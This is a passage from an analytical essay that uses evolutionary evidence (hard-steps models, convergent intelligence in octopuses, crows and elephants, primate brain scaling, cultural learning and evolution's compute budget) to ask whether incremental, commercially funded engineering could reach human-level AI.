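Hanson calculated the figure for seven steps in 1998. A 21% chance is not unusual, so the dates are only weak evidence against seven steps, but they are very strong evidence against a hundred. If intelligence had required hundreds of unlikely steps, the planets where it evolved would nearly always complete them just before becoming uninhabitable, and we would expect to find our oceans about to boil.

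The model's best guess for the number of steps is 4. On average, the time left over after the last step is *T*/(*n* + 1), and 5.5/(*n* + 1) equals the remaining 1.1 billion years when *n* is 4. Carter had arrived at a lower number because he thought the Earth had several billion years left. He raised his count after newer climate models gave it less time, as the title of *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) indicates. According to Hanson's *New Hard Steps Results*, the statistician David Aldous has shown that similar results hold when evolution can take many branching routes of varying difficulty.

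### Why success hides difficulty

The chances per year cancelled out of the formula, so we can't tell from the dates how difficult each hard step was. This is surprising, because the time a task takes is usually a fair guide to its difficulty. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* compares the problem to timing crows as they solve puzzles of unknown difficulty. If a crow solves one puzzle in seconds and another in an hour, the second is probably harder.

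Hanson showed how this inference fails when we hear only about successes. Imagine that someone has one hour to open five locks in a row by trying combinations at random. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, and each extra dial makes a lock ten times slower to open. I estimate that about one attempt in ten thousand succeeds.

| Dials on the lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
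|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

In the successful attempts, the easy locks take about their usual time. The two hardest take an average of 0.24 hours each, although one is normally ten times slower than the other, and the average time left at the end is also 0.24 hours. Someone who spends most of the hour on one hard lock has no time for the others, so the successful attempts are those in which every hard lock happened to open quickly. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in these attempts.

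In the model, hard steps on successful planets fall more or less at random over the available time. Suppose there were seven and the arrival of humans was the last. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, so each of the six earlier steps had a chance of 6 million in 4.4 billion, about 0.14%, of falling since then. The chance that any of them did is about 0.8%. This fits Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that at most one hard step has probably occurred since the split.

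An engineer who could build something like a chimpanzee's mind would therefore face at most one more hard step. That step could still be extremely difficult, because the model covers only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one is.

The count also misses some ways evolution can be lucky. In *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, Hanson describes "try-once" steps, at which a planet has a single chance and either passes or fails permanently. Such a step involves no waiting, so we can't detect it from the dates of evolutionary events. Shulman and Bostrom give a possible example. Several kinds of nervous system might be able to evolve, but the first to appear takes over, and only a rare kind can develop into a human brain. Most planets would get stuck, while a lucky planet's history would look ordinary. Engineers can get stuck too, but they can more easily abandon a design and start again.

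Catastrophes could also remove the limit on recent steps. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended the model to include disasters that wipe out an earlier innovation. Success may then require several hard steps before the next disaster. Hard steps can therefore cluster, and there may have been more of them than the simple model suggests.

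### How rare intelligence might be

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose four major transitions: the origin of life, the first eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants), sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They used the dates of these transitions to estimate how long each would take on average, rather than estimating how many hard steps there were. Before looking at the dates, they gave equal weight to every power of ten for this average time, from a few minutes to 10<sup>19</sup> years.

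They then asked how much probability they assigned to averages that would give a planet like Earth more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time.

| Transitions in the model | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

The dates make a large difference because they rule out short averages. If eukaryotes typically took a million years to evolve, we would not expect a delay of two billion. Nothing similar rules out long averages. An average of a trillion years fits the fossil record as well as one of 10<sup>19</sup> years, because in either case the observers would be on a planet where eukaryotes evolved far sooner than average.

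How rare intelligence appears to be therefore depends on the longest average wait for a transition that they were willing to consider. In the model with three transitions, they would have had to rule out averages above 40 billion years to assign even a 10% probability to intelligence having a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They call such a limit unrealistically low, since nobody understands these transitions well enough to exclude longer waits. That is reasonable, but it means that the claim of *extreme* rarity comes largely from how little we know. I put more trust in the weaker claim that intelligence did not evolve quickly, though even that claim assumes that each transition was possible as soon as the one before it had happened.

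### A late start

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) challenge that assumption in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They point out that Carter treated the Earth as unchanging, though it changed enormously. The air held almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. Humans could not have evolved much before then, even with extraordinary luck, so we may have arrived late because the Earth was slow to become suitable.

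Suppose the air became breathable 0.4 billion years ago and will stay so for another billion. We then arrived only 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of the way through the period in which we could have lived. If evolving intelligence took one hard step after the rise of oxygen, 29% of the planets where it evolved in time would get there as early as we did. With two hard steps, 8% would, and with three, only 2%. The dates are therefore no longer evidence of a hard step in this period, though they are easily consistent with one.

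The other reason for thinking the supposed hard steps improbable is that they seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer several possible explanations for this. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and then died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available food and space, leaving none for others. Or it may have destroyed the conditions that made the innovation possible. For example, life probably began when the air had no oxygen, which living things later added.

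One example is an amoeba called *Paulinella*, which began to acquire its own light-capturing structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago. Biologists had long thought that complex cells had done this only once, more than a billion years ago, in the ancestors of plants and algae. Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know they had existed.

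The changes in the Earth may themselves have been unlikely, in which case the luck was geological rather than biological. Mills and colleagues accept this, and say that they have not proved the hard-steps model wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tried a version in which the last transitions had to wait for oxygen. This made short average waits more plausible, but the researchers still placed over 60% of their belief on averages that give a planet less than one chance in 10<sup>12</sup>. The reason was the same as before, that the evidence does not rule out very long waits.

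Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two accounts by adding *D*, the total time during which the next step was impossible. The average time of the last step becomes

(*n* × *T* + *D*) / (*n* + 1).

Watson puts the habitable period at about 5.7 billion years and our arrival about 4.56 billion years into it. Without delays, that timing fits four hard steps. With delays totaling 1.5 billion years, it fits two or three, since our expected arrival would be at 4.3 billion years with two steps and 4.65 billion with three. Hanson, responding to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, prefers roughly three to nine hard steps but also allows fewer if delays took up some of the time.

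Watson's candidates are photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the eukaryotic cell, and whatever separates humans from other animals. He includes humans because he sees no basic reason why a species with technology could not have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues doubt even the human candidate, since other human species may have been developing similar abilities before ours displaced them.

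Astronomers may eventually settle part of the dispute. If oxygen-rich air is common on planets like Earth, photosynthesis was probably not a hard step, but we would learn little about brains from this.

### What an engineer can take from evolution

Engineers do not have to repeat the whole history of life. Computers run on electricity from the grid, so it makes no difference to their designers if photosynthesis was a one-in-a-trillion accident. If the difficult steps in evolution came before there were brains, intelligent machines could be fairly easy to build even if intelligent life is extremely rare. The evidence that evolution's steps were easy is strongest for the more recent ones, which is why Shulman and Bostrom think the evolutionary argument survives in a weakened form. SIA supports this weaker version strongly, and SSA perhaps moderately.

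The main remaining worry is that there was one very hard step near the end, and language is the leading candidate. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language and the genetic code as the two great bottlenecks. In a scenario described by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, language needed a particular combination of 40 genetic changes, each with two possible forms, and none was useful until all were in place. Selection could not have built up that combination piece by piece, and a random set of forms would be the right one about once in 2<sup>40</sup>, or a trillion, tries. Other researchers think that language developed gradually because each improvement helped, as with the eye.

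AI developers have built models that learned language, despite whatever made it hard to evolve. The models learned from text that people had already written, so they started with what evolution had produced and did not need the same luck. Their success is also free of the selection effect, because we would still be here if they had failed. It is now much better evidence that engineers can match evolution than anything in the fossil record. But companies that wanted general intelligence funded much of that success, so it doesn't show what would have happened without that funding.

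Evolution proves that a search with no goal can produce human-level intelligence, but this supports the idea that unplanned work is enough less than it first appears to. Unless we accept the self-indication assumption (SIA), we cannot infer from our existence how many planets failed to evolve such intelligence for each one that succeeded. A company that relies on blind trial and error therefore cannot assume it will be as lucky as the Earth was.

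Even if our existence shows that intelligence is easy to evolve, it could still take a long time to arise. In the hard-steps model, a step counts as easy if it usually happens within the life of a planet, so a step that takes 100 million years on average is easy. Software engineers can try new designs far faster than animals can breed, but how much faster they would get through such a step depends on whether each small change along the way improves the product enough for someone to keep it.

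## What the evolutionary record says about a gradual path

A firm that improves its software one release at a time can reach human-level intelligence only if there are useful versions at every stage along the way. Natural selection worked under the same restriction, since each of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had. Living animals and fossil skulls provide some evidence of what that path was like. Animals outside our ancestry are especially helpful, because people could have evolved whether or not those animals were clever.

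### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages. Shulman and Bostrom use it to get around the selection effect on human ancestry. We were bound to find intelligence among our own ancestors, but we could easily have lived on a planet where no crows were intelligent. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the intelligence of crows is therefore evidence that crow-like intelligence is not very hard to evolve from the common ancestor of crows and humans.

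The octopus is the example most distantly related to us. Its last common ancestor with humans, which was also an ancestor of earthworms, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and signal to one another visually. Crows separated from our line much later. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, though nobody had trained her to. Elephants also use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors.

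The dates in this table come from Shulman and Bostrom. The elephant's neuron count comes from Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, and most of the other figures are round numbers from the economist DeLong, in *Do Birds Do It Much Better?*

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) | Brain (grams) | Neurons (billions) | Neurons in the cortex or its nearest equivalent (billions) |
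|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | at least 560 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Crow | 300 | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Elephant | 100 | 5,000 | 257 | 5 |
| Chimpanzee | 6 | 400 | 28 | 6 |
| Human | – | 1,300 | 86 | 16 |

Brain weight is a poor guide to ability. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün thinks that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). DeLong attributes this to birds' small, closely packed neurons, which give a crow more neurons per gram and shorten the distance signals travel.

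These animals may also have become clever for different reasons. Many biologists think that large brains evolved to keep track of a complicated social life, but octopuses mostly live alone. Nautilus' *How the Rule-Breaking Octopus Is Rewriting the Evolution of Intelligence* describes a comparison of 79 species of octopuses and their relatives. Species from complex habitats such as the sea floor, where a clever hunter can find rich prey, tended to have larger brains, while brain size had no detectable link with social behaviour. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that intelligence is useful in more than one way of life. A blind search is more likely to reach an ability that is useful for several different reasons.

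### How birds and mammals came to have similar circuits

Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the neocortex, an outer sheet of brain tissue with six layers of neurons. Birds have no such sheet, and for decades anatomists took this to mean that birds acted mostly on reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten mapped the circuits in birds' brains and found that they resembled those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the neocortex and the bird circuits grew from different regions, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

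Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 mostly support separate evolution. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared how one kind of circuit forms in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, one group of neurons in the circuit receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

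The researchers injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that labeled the neurons forming at that time. In one of the two bird regions they studied, the receiving neurons formed first, whereas in the mouse neocortex other neurons form before the receiving ones. The bird and mouse circuits also grow from different parts of the embryo's brain. Circuits inherited from a common ancestor should develop in much the same way, so the researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved this design separately after their last common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago.

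They did, however, start with some shared parts. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. Many of the excitatory types, which pass signals on, had diverged. The third study found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that guides the development of these regions. Similar circuits seem to have evolved twice, using some old parts and some new ones.

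This supports the idea that good brain designs are not isolated accidents. If only one arrangement of neurons worked, and evolution had found it by extraordinary luck, a second lineage would be very unlikely to find it too. But these circuits process sight and other senses. Nobody has shown in the same detail that the circuits for planning or making tools evolved twice.

### What clever animals cannot settle

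Shulman lists three ways to interpret the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between clever animals and humans. Or their wormlike common ancestor may already have had an unusually good nervous system design that was easy to extend, and without that design we would not be here to notice.

The history of eyes is a reason to take the last possibility seriously. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes that appear to have evolved separately, but all of them detect light with proteins called opsins and share certain regulatory genes inherited from their common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some obscure mechanism dating from the time of that ancestor could be essential to every intelligent brain, and could have been very unlikely to arise.

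In *Paleontological Tests*, the astrobiologist Lineweaver (2007) takes this argument much further. Earth's animals shared ancestors for about 3.5 billion years before they evolved eyes separately, and their lineages have been split for only about 500 million years, or 12% of the total. He argues that animals with the same genes and the same ways of building a head will evolve some of the same changes, even if nothing in nature generally favours intelligence.

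Lineweaver also objects to treating the growth of brains along the human line as evidence of a general trend. Elephants have the longest noses, so tracing their ancestry will show noses getting longer, but this doesn't mean that animals in general are evolving towards trunks. On a chart of relative brain size, most groups stayed about where they were after they separated from the human line, except for birds, dolphins, and a group containing hoofed animals and carnivores.

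He wanted to estimate how often intelligence evolves on other planets, where life would not share our genes. Engineers are in a better position than an alien species because they can study a neuron and imitate it. A shared inheritance is a problem for them only if it contains something difficult that they have not noticed. Shulman and Bostrom thought in 2012 that early neurons might contain such a difficulty. This seems less likely now that networks of very simple artificial neurons can write essays and prove theorems.

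Lineweaver's other, more serious objection is that only one species has evolved human-like intelligence, which he defines as the ability to build a radio telescope. Octopuses have evolved separately from us for about 600 million years, and dolphins have had large brains for 20 million, but neither has evolved this ability. Dolphins lack hands. Elephants can handle objects with their trunks, but 97.5% of their neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that this may reflect specialised sensing and movement. So an elephant's brain might not become human-like just by growing. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom note that a chess program can beat every human without being the start of a general intelligence.

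Another possible reason there is no second technological species is that the first one on a planet usually prevents others from arising. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes how strongly a way of life rewards a trait from how many species it has room for. Humans have taken over the role of dominant toolmaker and driven many animals extinct, including, Shulman and Bostrom think, all our closest relatives. This could explain the lack of rivals since humans appeared, but not why dolphins and elephants didn't develop technology in the long time they had before that. The last part of the path was therefore probably not quick. We can't judge how difficult it was from our own success, because we could only be here to observe the result if at least one species had succeeded.

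### A larger primate brain

The human brain is about three times as large as a great ape's. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who led the elephant study, argues in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that this difference mostly did not come from a major new design. If it did, engineers might need a major new idea to get from a chimpanzee-like program to a human-like one. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolve brain tissue into a liquid and count the cell nuclei in samples of it, which gives a reliable cell count for each part of the brain.

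Neuron counts show that the relationship between brain size and number of neurons differs between groups of mammals. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because its neurons are also bigger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is only 10 or 11 times as large. This is why a cow and a chimpanzee can both have brains of about 400 grams but very different abilities.

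The figures in the table allow a rough check on whether humans follow the primate rule. Humans have about 3.1 times as many neurons as chimpanzees (86/28). If brain weight grows in proportion, a human brain should weigh about 3.1 × 400 = 1,240 grams, which is close to the actual figure. Under the rodent rule, it would weigh more than 2,000 grams. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, remarkable mainly for its number of neurons.

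*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* explains how a small genetic change could have had this effect. A primate's brain grows quickly before birth, and human brains continue to grow at that rate into early infancy because the expression of a few regulatory genes changed. Evolution often produces new species through changes of this kind, so the size of our brains did not require an unusual type of mutation.

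Some parts of the neocortex grew more than others. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex but only 17% of the chimpanzee's. If the whole neocortex tripled, the prefrontal part grew about fivefold. That is still a change in proportion rather than a new organ, though neuron counts would not reveal every difference in wiring.

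Fossils suggest that hominin brains grew gradually. Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 measurements of skull capacity from hominins, the group containing humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, to test whether brains grew mainly when new species appeared or during the lifetime of each species. Relative to body size, brains grew within species, over about 7 million years, and grew faster in the more recent species. The dates and family relationships of many fossils are uncertain, so the researchers repeated each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible values.

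*Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* also finds that brain size increased gradually overall. It attributes 64% or 88% of the increase to change within lineages, depending on how many species the fossils represent. Most of the rest came from the arrival of larger-brained species and the extinction of smaller-brained ones.

Brains also use a lot of energy, which makes a gradual increase in their size more informative. The human brain is 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. If energy use is proportional to the number of neurons, a brain with a chimpanzee's 28 billion would use about 7%. Our ancestors had to find the extra food at every stage, so larger brains probably brought some benefit throughout. The commercial equivalent is a series of products that each roughly cover their running costs.

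Brain size could have risen steadily even if human intelligence depended on one lucky change in how the brain works. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on a discussion forum, describes a scenario in which intelligence has an easy part, which natural selection can improve, and a hard part, which appeared once in a chimpanzee-like ancestor by extraordinary luck. Selection then enlarged the easy part to make use of the hard one, and skulls record only that enlargement. One reader replied that chimpanzees already solve problems and seem to understand what others are thinking, which would mean the hard part appeared earlier. The post's author called its treatment of selection effects badly oversimplified. But the scenario is consistent with every fossil described above.

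### A small change and a large jump

Human power grew out of proportion to human brains. Chimpanzees still live in a few African forests, while humans, with three times as many neurons, have spread farms across the planet and landed on the Moon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated such questions with Hanson at length, and they and their colleagues published the debate as a book. Yudkowsky thinks the human case shows how much a small improvement in a mind can achieve. On his reading, evolution needed only a modest amount of extra brain and relatively little extra design work to get from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans, who have a different kind of power. AI might therefore improve slowly for years and then become vastly more capable after a change that looks minor.

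Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and raising young in a forest, not for being good at technology. Humans are better than chimpanzees at surviving and raising young, but not by an enormous margin. Simple changes that would make an animal much better at science could remain unused for millions of years because nothing was selecting for scientific ability. AI companies do select for scientific ability, so they should find such changes early, while the resulting systems are still weak.

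AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the same reply and predicts on that basis that someone who deliberately bred apes for human-like success could probably produce an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat worse. The jump from ape to human would then be a series of smaller steps.

AI progress has so far looked more like what Christiano expected. The length of tasks that models can complete, as METR measures it, grew between eightfold and tenfold each year from 2022 to 2025. That is very fast, but no single year stands out. A jump could still come later, since Yudkowsky does not say in his argument which small change would cause it.

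Christiano's reply is less convincing if nobody deliberately invests in human-level machines, because it depends on developers selecting for general ability. Firms would instead select for good translations and accurate advertising, much as evolution selected chimpanzees for living in the forest. Simple changes that would make a program far more general could then go unnoticed for a long time, until somebody made one for another reason. A sudden jump is therefore more likely without deliberate investment than with it. Firms that sell programming tools would reduce this effect, because their customers pay directly for the ability to make technology.

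A long, expensive stretch of development with nothing to sell would be an obstacle to incremental engineering, but a sudden jump in power need not be. If a firm already had a program about as intelligent as a chimpanzee and needed only three times as much computing and a few adjustments to reach human level, it could get there through an ordinary upgrade.

### Learning from other people

Another explanation of the jump is that humans are far better than chimpanzees at learning from one another, though not enormously cleverer as individuals. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Tomasello are its best-known advocates, and DeLong summarises their work. A crow can bend a wire into a hook, but its offspring will probably have to rediscover the trick. Human children copy what adults do, even steps whose purpose they don't understand, and adults teach them. Each generation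 keeps most of what the last one knew and adds something, which Tomasello calls the ratchet effect.

A simple model shows why a small improvement in copying can have a large effect. Suppose a group invents 10 new techniques in each generation, and its children successfully learn a fraction *r* of those that already exist. The number of techniques stops growing when inventions just replace losses, which happens at

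10 / (1 − *r*).

| Share of techniques that children learn | Techniques the group eventually has |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 |

If each child learns 99% of the group's techniques instead of 90%, each is only a tenth better at learning, but the group ends up with ten times as many techniques, even though nobody becomes better at inventing. The increase takes time, since a group that starts with no techniques and learns 99% in each generation needs about 70 generations to reach 500 techniques.

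The number of people also matters. If disaster or isolation leaves a group with a fifth of its inventors, its stock of techniques will eventually shrink to a fifth of its former size. Henrich found something similar in Tasmania, where toolkits became simpler after the island was cut off from Australia.

The archaeological record shows that culture began to build up early and did so slowly. At Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a site in Israel about 750,000 years old, people controlled fire, caught at least nine types of fish and made a range of tools from stone they had brought from a distance. Henrich argues from such sites that culture had been accumulating for hundreds of thousands of years, and probably for millions. Farming and cities came very late, after a great deal of culture had already accumulated.

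Culture may also have been difficult to start. An animal that copies unusually well gains little if its neighbours know nothing complicated, so natural selection favours good copying only weakly until a useful stock of techniques exists. This could explain why crows and elephants, which are clever enough to invent things, never began to accumulate inventions. It would be a gap in the gradual path, though in the animals' social lives rather than their brains.

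AI developers do not have to cross that gap. One trained model can be copied perfectly any number of times, and people have already written down much of what they know. If accumulated culture explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, a machine with only moderately good general learning could become very capable by absorbing that culture, roughly as language models did.

### How much searching evolution did

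A gradual path can still be too long for anyone to follow. Shulman and Bostrom measured its length by the speed a computer would need to replay the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They estimated 10<sup>37</sup> FLOPS using a very simple model of the neuron, which needs 1,000 operations per second for each neuron. The most detailed models need about 10<sup>10</sup>, while models that represent groups of neurons together could need as little as one.

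The upper end of their range, 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS, follows from their inputs of 10<sup>25</sup> neurons and a billionfold speed-up:

10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS.

The lower end, 10<sup>31</sup> FLOPS, does not. With one operation per second for each neuron, the result is

10<sup>25</sup> × 1 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup> FLOPS.

The figure of 10<sup>31</sup> would be right only if a neuron needed just a thousandth of an operation per second. They may have subtracted the last three orders of magnitude twice. The error makes the task look a thousand times easier than their own assumptions imply, though their uncertainty about how much waste an engineer could avoid is much larger.

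These figures are speeds, measured in operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so a computer running at 10<sup>34</sup> FLOPS for a year performs about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at the funder Open Philanthropy, reached a similar total in 2020. She estimated that all nervous systems alive at once perform the equivalent of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPS, and multiplied this by 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of evolution to get 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. The two estimates agree partly because they rest on similar assumptions, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

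The largest training runs are tiny in comparison. Developers rarely publish the totals now, but Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. A generous guess at the largest run possible in 2026 is a million chips of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS each, running for 100 days at 40% of full speed, which comes to about 3.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

| Search | Speed (FLOPS) | Total operations (FLOP) |
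|---|---|---|
| Evolution in one year, most detailed neurons | 10<sup>44</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |
| Evolution in one year, simple neurons | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Evolution in one year, corrected low end | 10<sup>34</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Cotra's estimate, over evolution's actual time | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| A million chips for 100 days | 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
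| Grok 4 | – | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Even the generous run falls short of Cotra's total by a factor of about 30 trillion. If engineers had to repeat evolution's search in full, no company or government could pay for it, so it would hardly matter whether the money came from a product budget or a deliberate investment.

Too few creatures have ever lived for evolution's search to have succeeded by luck alone. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum's very rough estimate of between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup>. Even 10<sup>40</sup> creatures, or about 2<sup>133</sup>, would be enough to try every combination of only 133 genetic choices with two options each. The human genome has about three billion letters. Many different genomes would presumably work, but evolution still must have kept partial successes and built on them.

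Baum did not account for life on other planets, which could give evolution more attempts. But even 10<sup>1000</sup> planets, each with as many creatures as Earth, would add only about 3,300 such choices. However lucky Earth was, most of the path to human intelligence must have been gradual. The path could still have included one or two large leaps of the kind that would stop a firm with no patience.

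### Text from evolved minds

Engineers have come close to human-level AI with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. Some of the saving comes from more efficient search, since engineers can plan and avoid much of evolution's waste. But language models also started with a huge quantity of human writing, which evolution had to produce, so the saving doesn't show that engineers search trillions of times more efficiently.

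A sentence such as "put the milk back in the fridge or it will go off" depends on eyes and hands that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and on a culture that has fridges. A model that learns to predict the sentence acquires some of the knowledge behind it without repeating that process. The computation used to train the model therefore doesn't include the computation that went into producing human minds. Comparing the two totals means comparing the work of learning from recorded knowledge with the work of producing that knowledge in the first place.

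Evolution also gave people brains that learn language from little data. Models appear to lack this ability, and developers have made up for it by training them on more text. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, more than 100,000 times as many.

The best evidence that engineers can do without inherited knowledge comes from games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any person by playing against itself, with no human games to study. But its designers supplied the rules, and a game has a clear winner and can be replayed millions of times an hour. Nobody has produced general intelligence by training a system in a simulated world without human data.

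The success of language models is therefore weak evidence that engineers could evolve a mind from scratch. This matters less for the question of deliberate investment, because the text the models learned from would have existed anyway. People wrote web pages and books for their own purposes, and a firm that wanted only a better translation program could have trained it on the same text, though with less money to do so.

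### Evolving programs with a trained model

Programmers have tried for decades to evolve software through random mutation and selection, but have rarely succeeded with large programs. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) compares the computing power available to programmers with that of biological evolution. Suppose a program of 1,000 characters, drawn from a set of 100, needs three particular characters changed. A process that alters three characters at random will make the right change about once in 160 trillion tries. Selection can't speed up the search if the first two changes bring no improvement without the third.

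AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, replaces random changes with suggestions from a language model. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a program that already works and a test that gives any version of it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better versions so far and shows them to Google's Gemini models, which suggest changes.
3. It runs the new versions and scores them.
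4. It keeps the promising ones, including some that differ from the current best, and repeats the cycle.

Gemini was trained on a great deal of code, so most of its suggestions at least make sense, and a search can succeed with thousands of them where it would need trillions of random changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

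Later systems also let the model learn during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps training a model on its own attempts at a single problem. It started from a model that OpenAI gives away and beat the best previous results on several problems in mathematics and programming, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* discusses how far along evolution's path an artificial search should begin, since a later start needs less computation. AlphaEvolve begins about as late as possible, with a model that has already learned from human programmers, so it doesn't repeat what evolution did. It also needs an automatic test to score its results. It can shorten a calculation, but it can't easily look for a more general mind, because nobody knows how to score one.

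Within those limits, AlphaEvolve is a good example of incremental engineering. One of its programs assigns jobs to Google's computers and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Another sped up a routine used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. Both were immediately useful to Google, regardless of anyone's views there on human-level machines. But Google could afford the search only because it had already paid to train Gemini.

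## Whether each step earns enough to fund the next

Some writers think that better AI will always attract funding, as Gemini did, because so many people stand to gain from it. If they are right, nobody has to plan the investment that leads to a human-level machine.

### Why somebody would pay

Chalmers used the word "defeater" for anything that keeps people from using their ability to build human-level AI. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters arise when people are disinclined to build such a machine, or when they actively prevent others from building one by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were more likely, but he doubted that anyone could keep up active prevention forever.

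Rivalry is the main reason to doubt that governments or companies would hold back the research. Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether their government might block it because of its dangers. They agreed that it would not, since a ban would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to companies. Unless some global body can enforce a permanent ban, they expect any unwillingness to do the research, and any efforts to prevent it, to be "local and temporary".

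Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described two incentives to build human-level AI in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). The economic incentive grows as programs approach human ability in more fields, because employers will want machines that are cheaper and more reliable than workers. The first-mover incentive appears once human-level AI looks within reach. Governments and companies would then see how much power the first to build it could gain, and might spend heavily to be first.

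A company that races to build the first human-level machine is making a deliberate investment. The first-mover incentive explains why such investment is likely, but it gives no reason to think that human-level AI could arise without it. Only the economic incentive could keep the work going if nobody were aiming for human-level AI. Rivalry also does little to fund steps that must be taken decades before that goal seems within reach.

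Chalmers noted that a lack of resources could count in his scheme either as a bad circumstance or as a sign that people never had the ability. He expected funding to last, but he was writing about machines that already surpass us and could find new resources for themselves. His expectation therefore doesn't settle who would pay for the machines that come before them.

### One stage that does not pay

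Ordinary commerce can produce human-level AI only if, at every stage, the profit a firm expects from the next saleable improvement covers the cost of developing it. The expected profit has to allow for failure. In *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, the American think tank ITIF gives the example of drug companies. Only 13.8% of the drugs that enter clinical trials win approval, so a company tests about seven for each one it can sell, and its earnings from that drug must also cover the cost of the failures.

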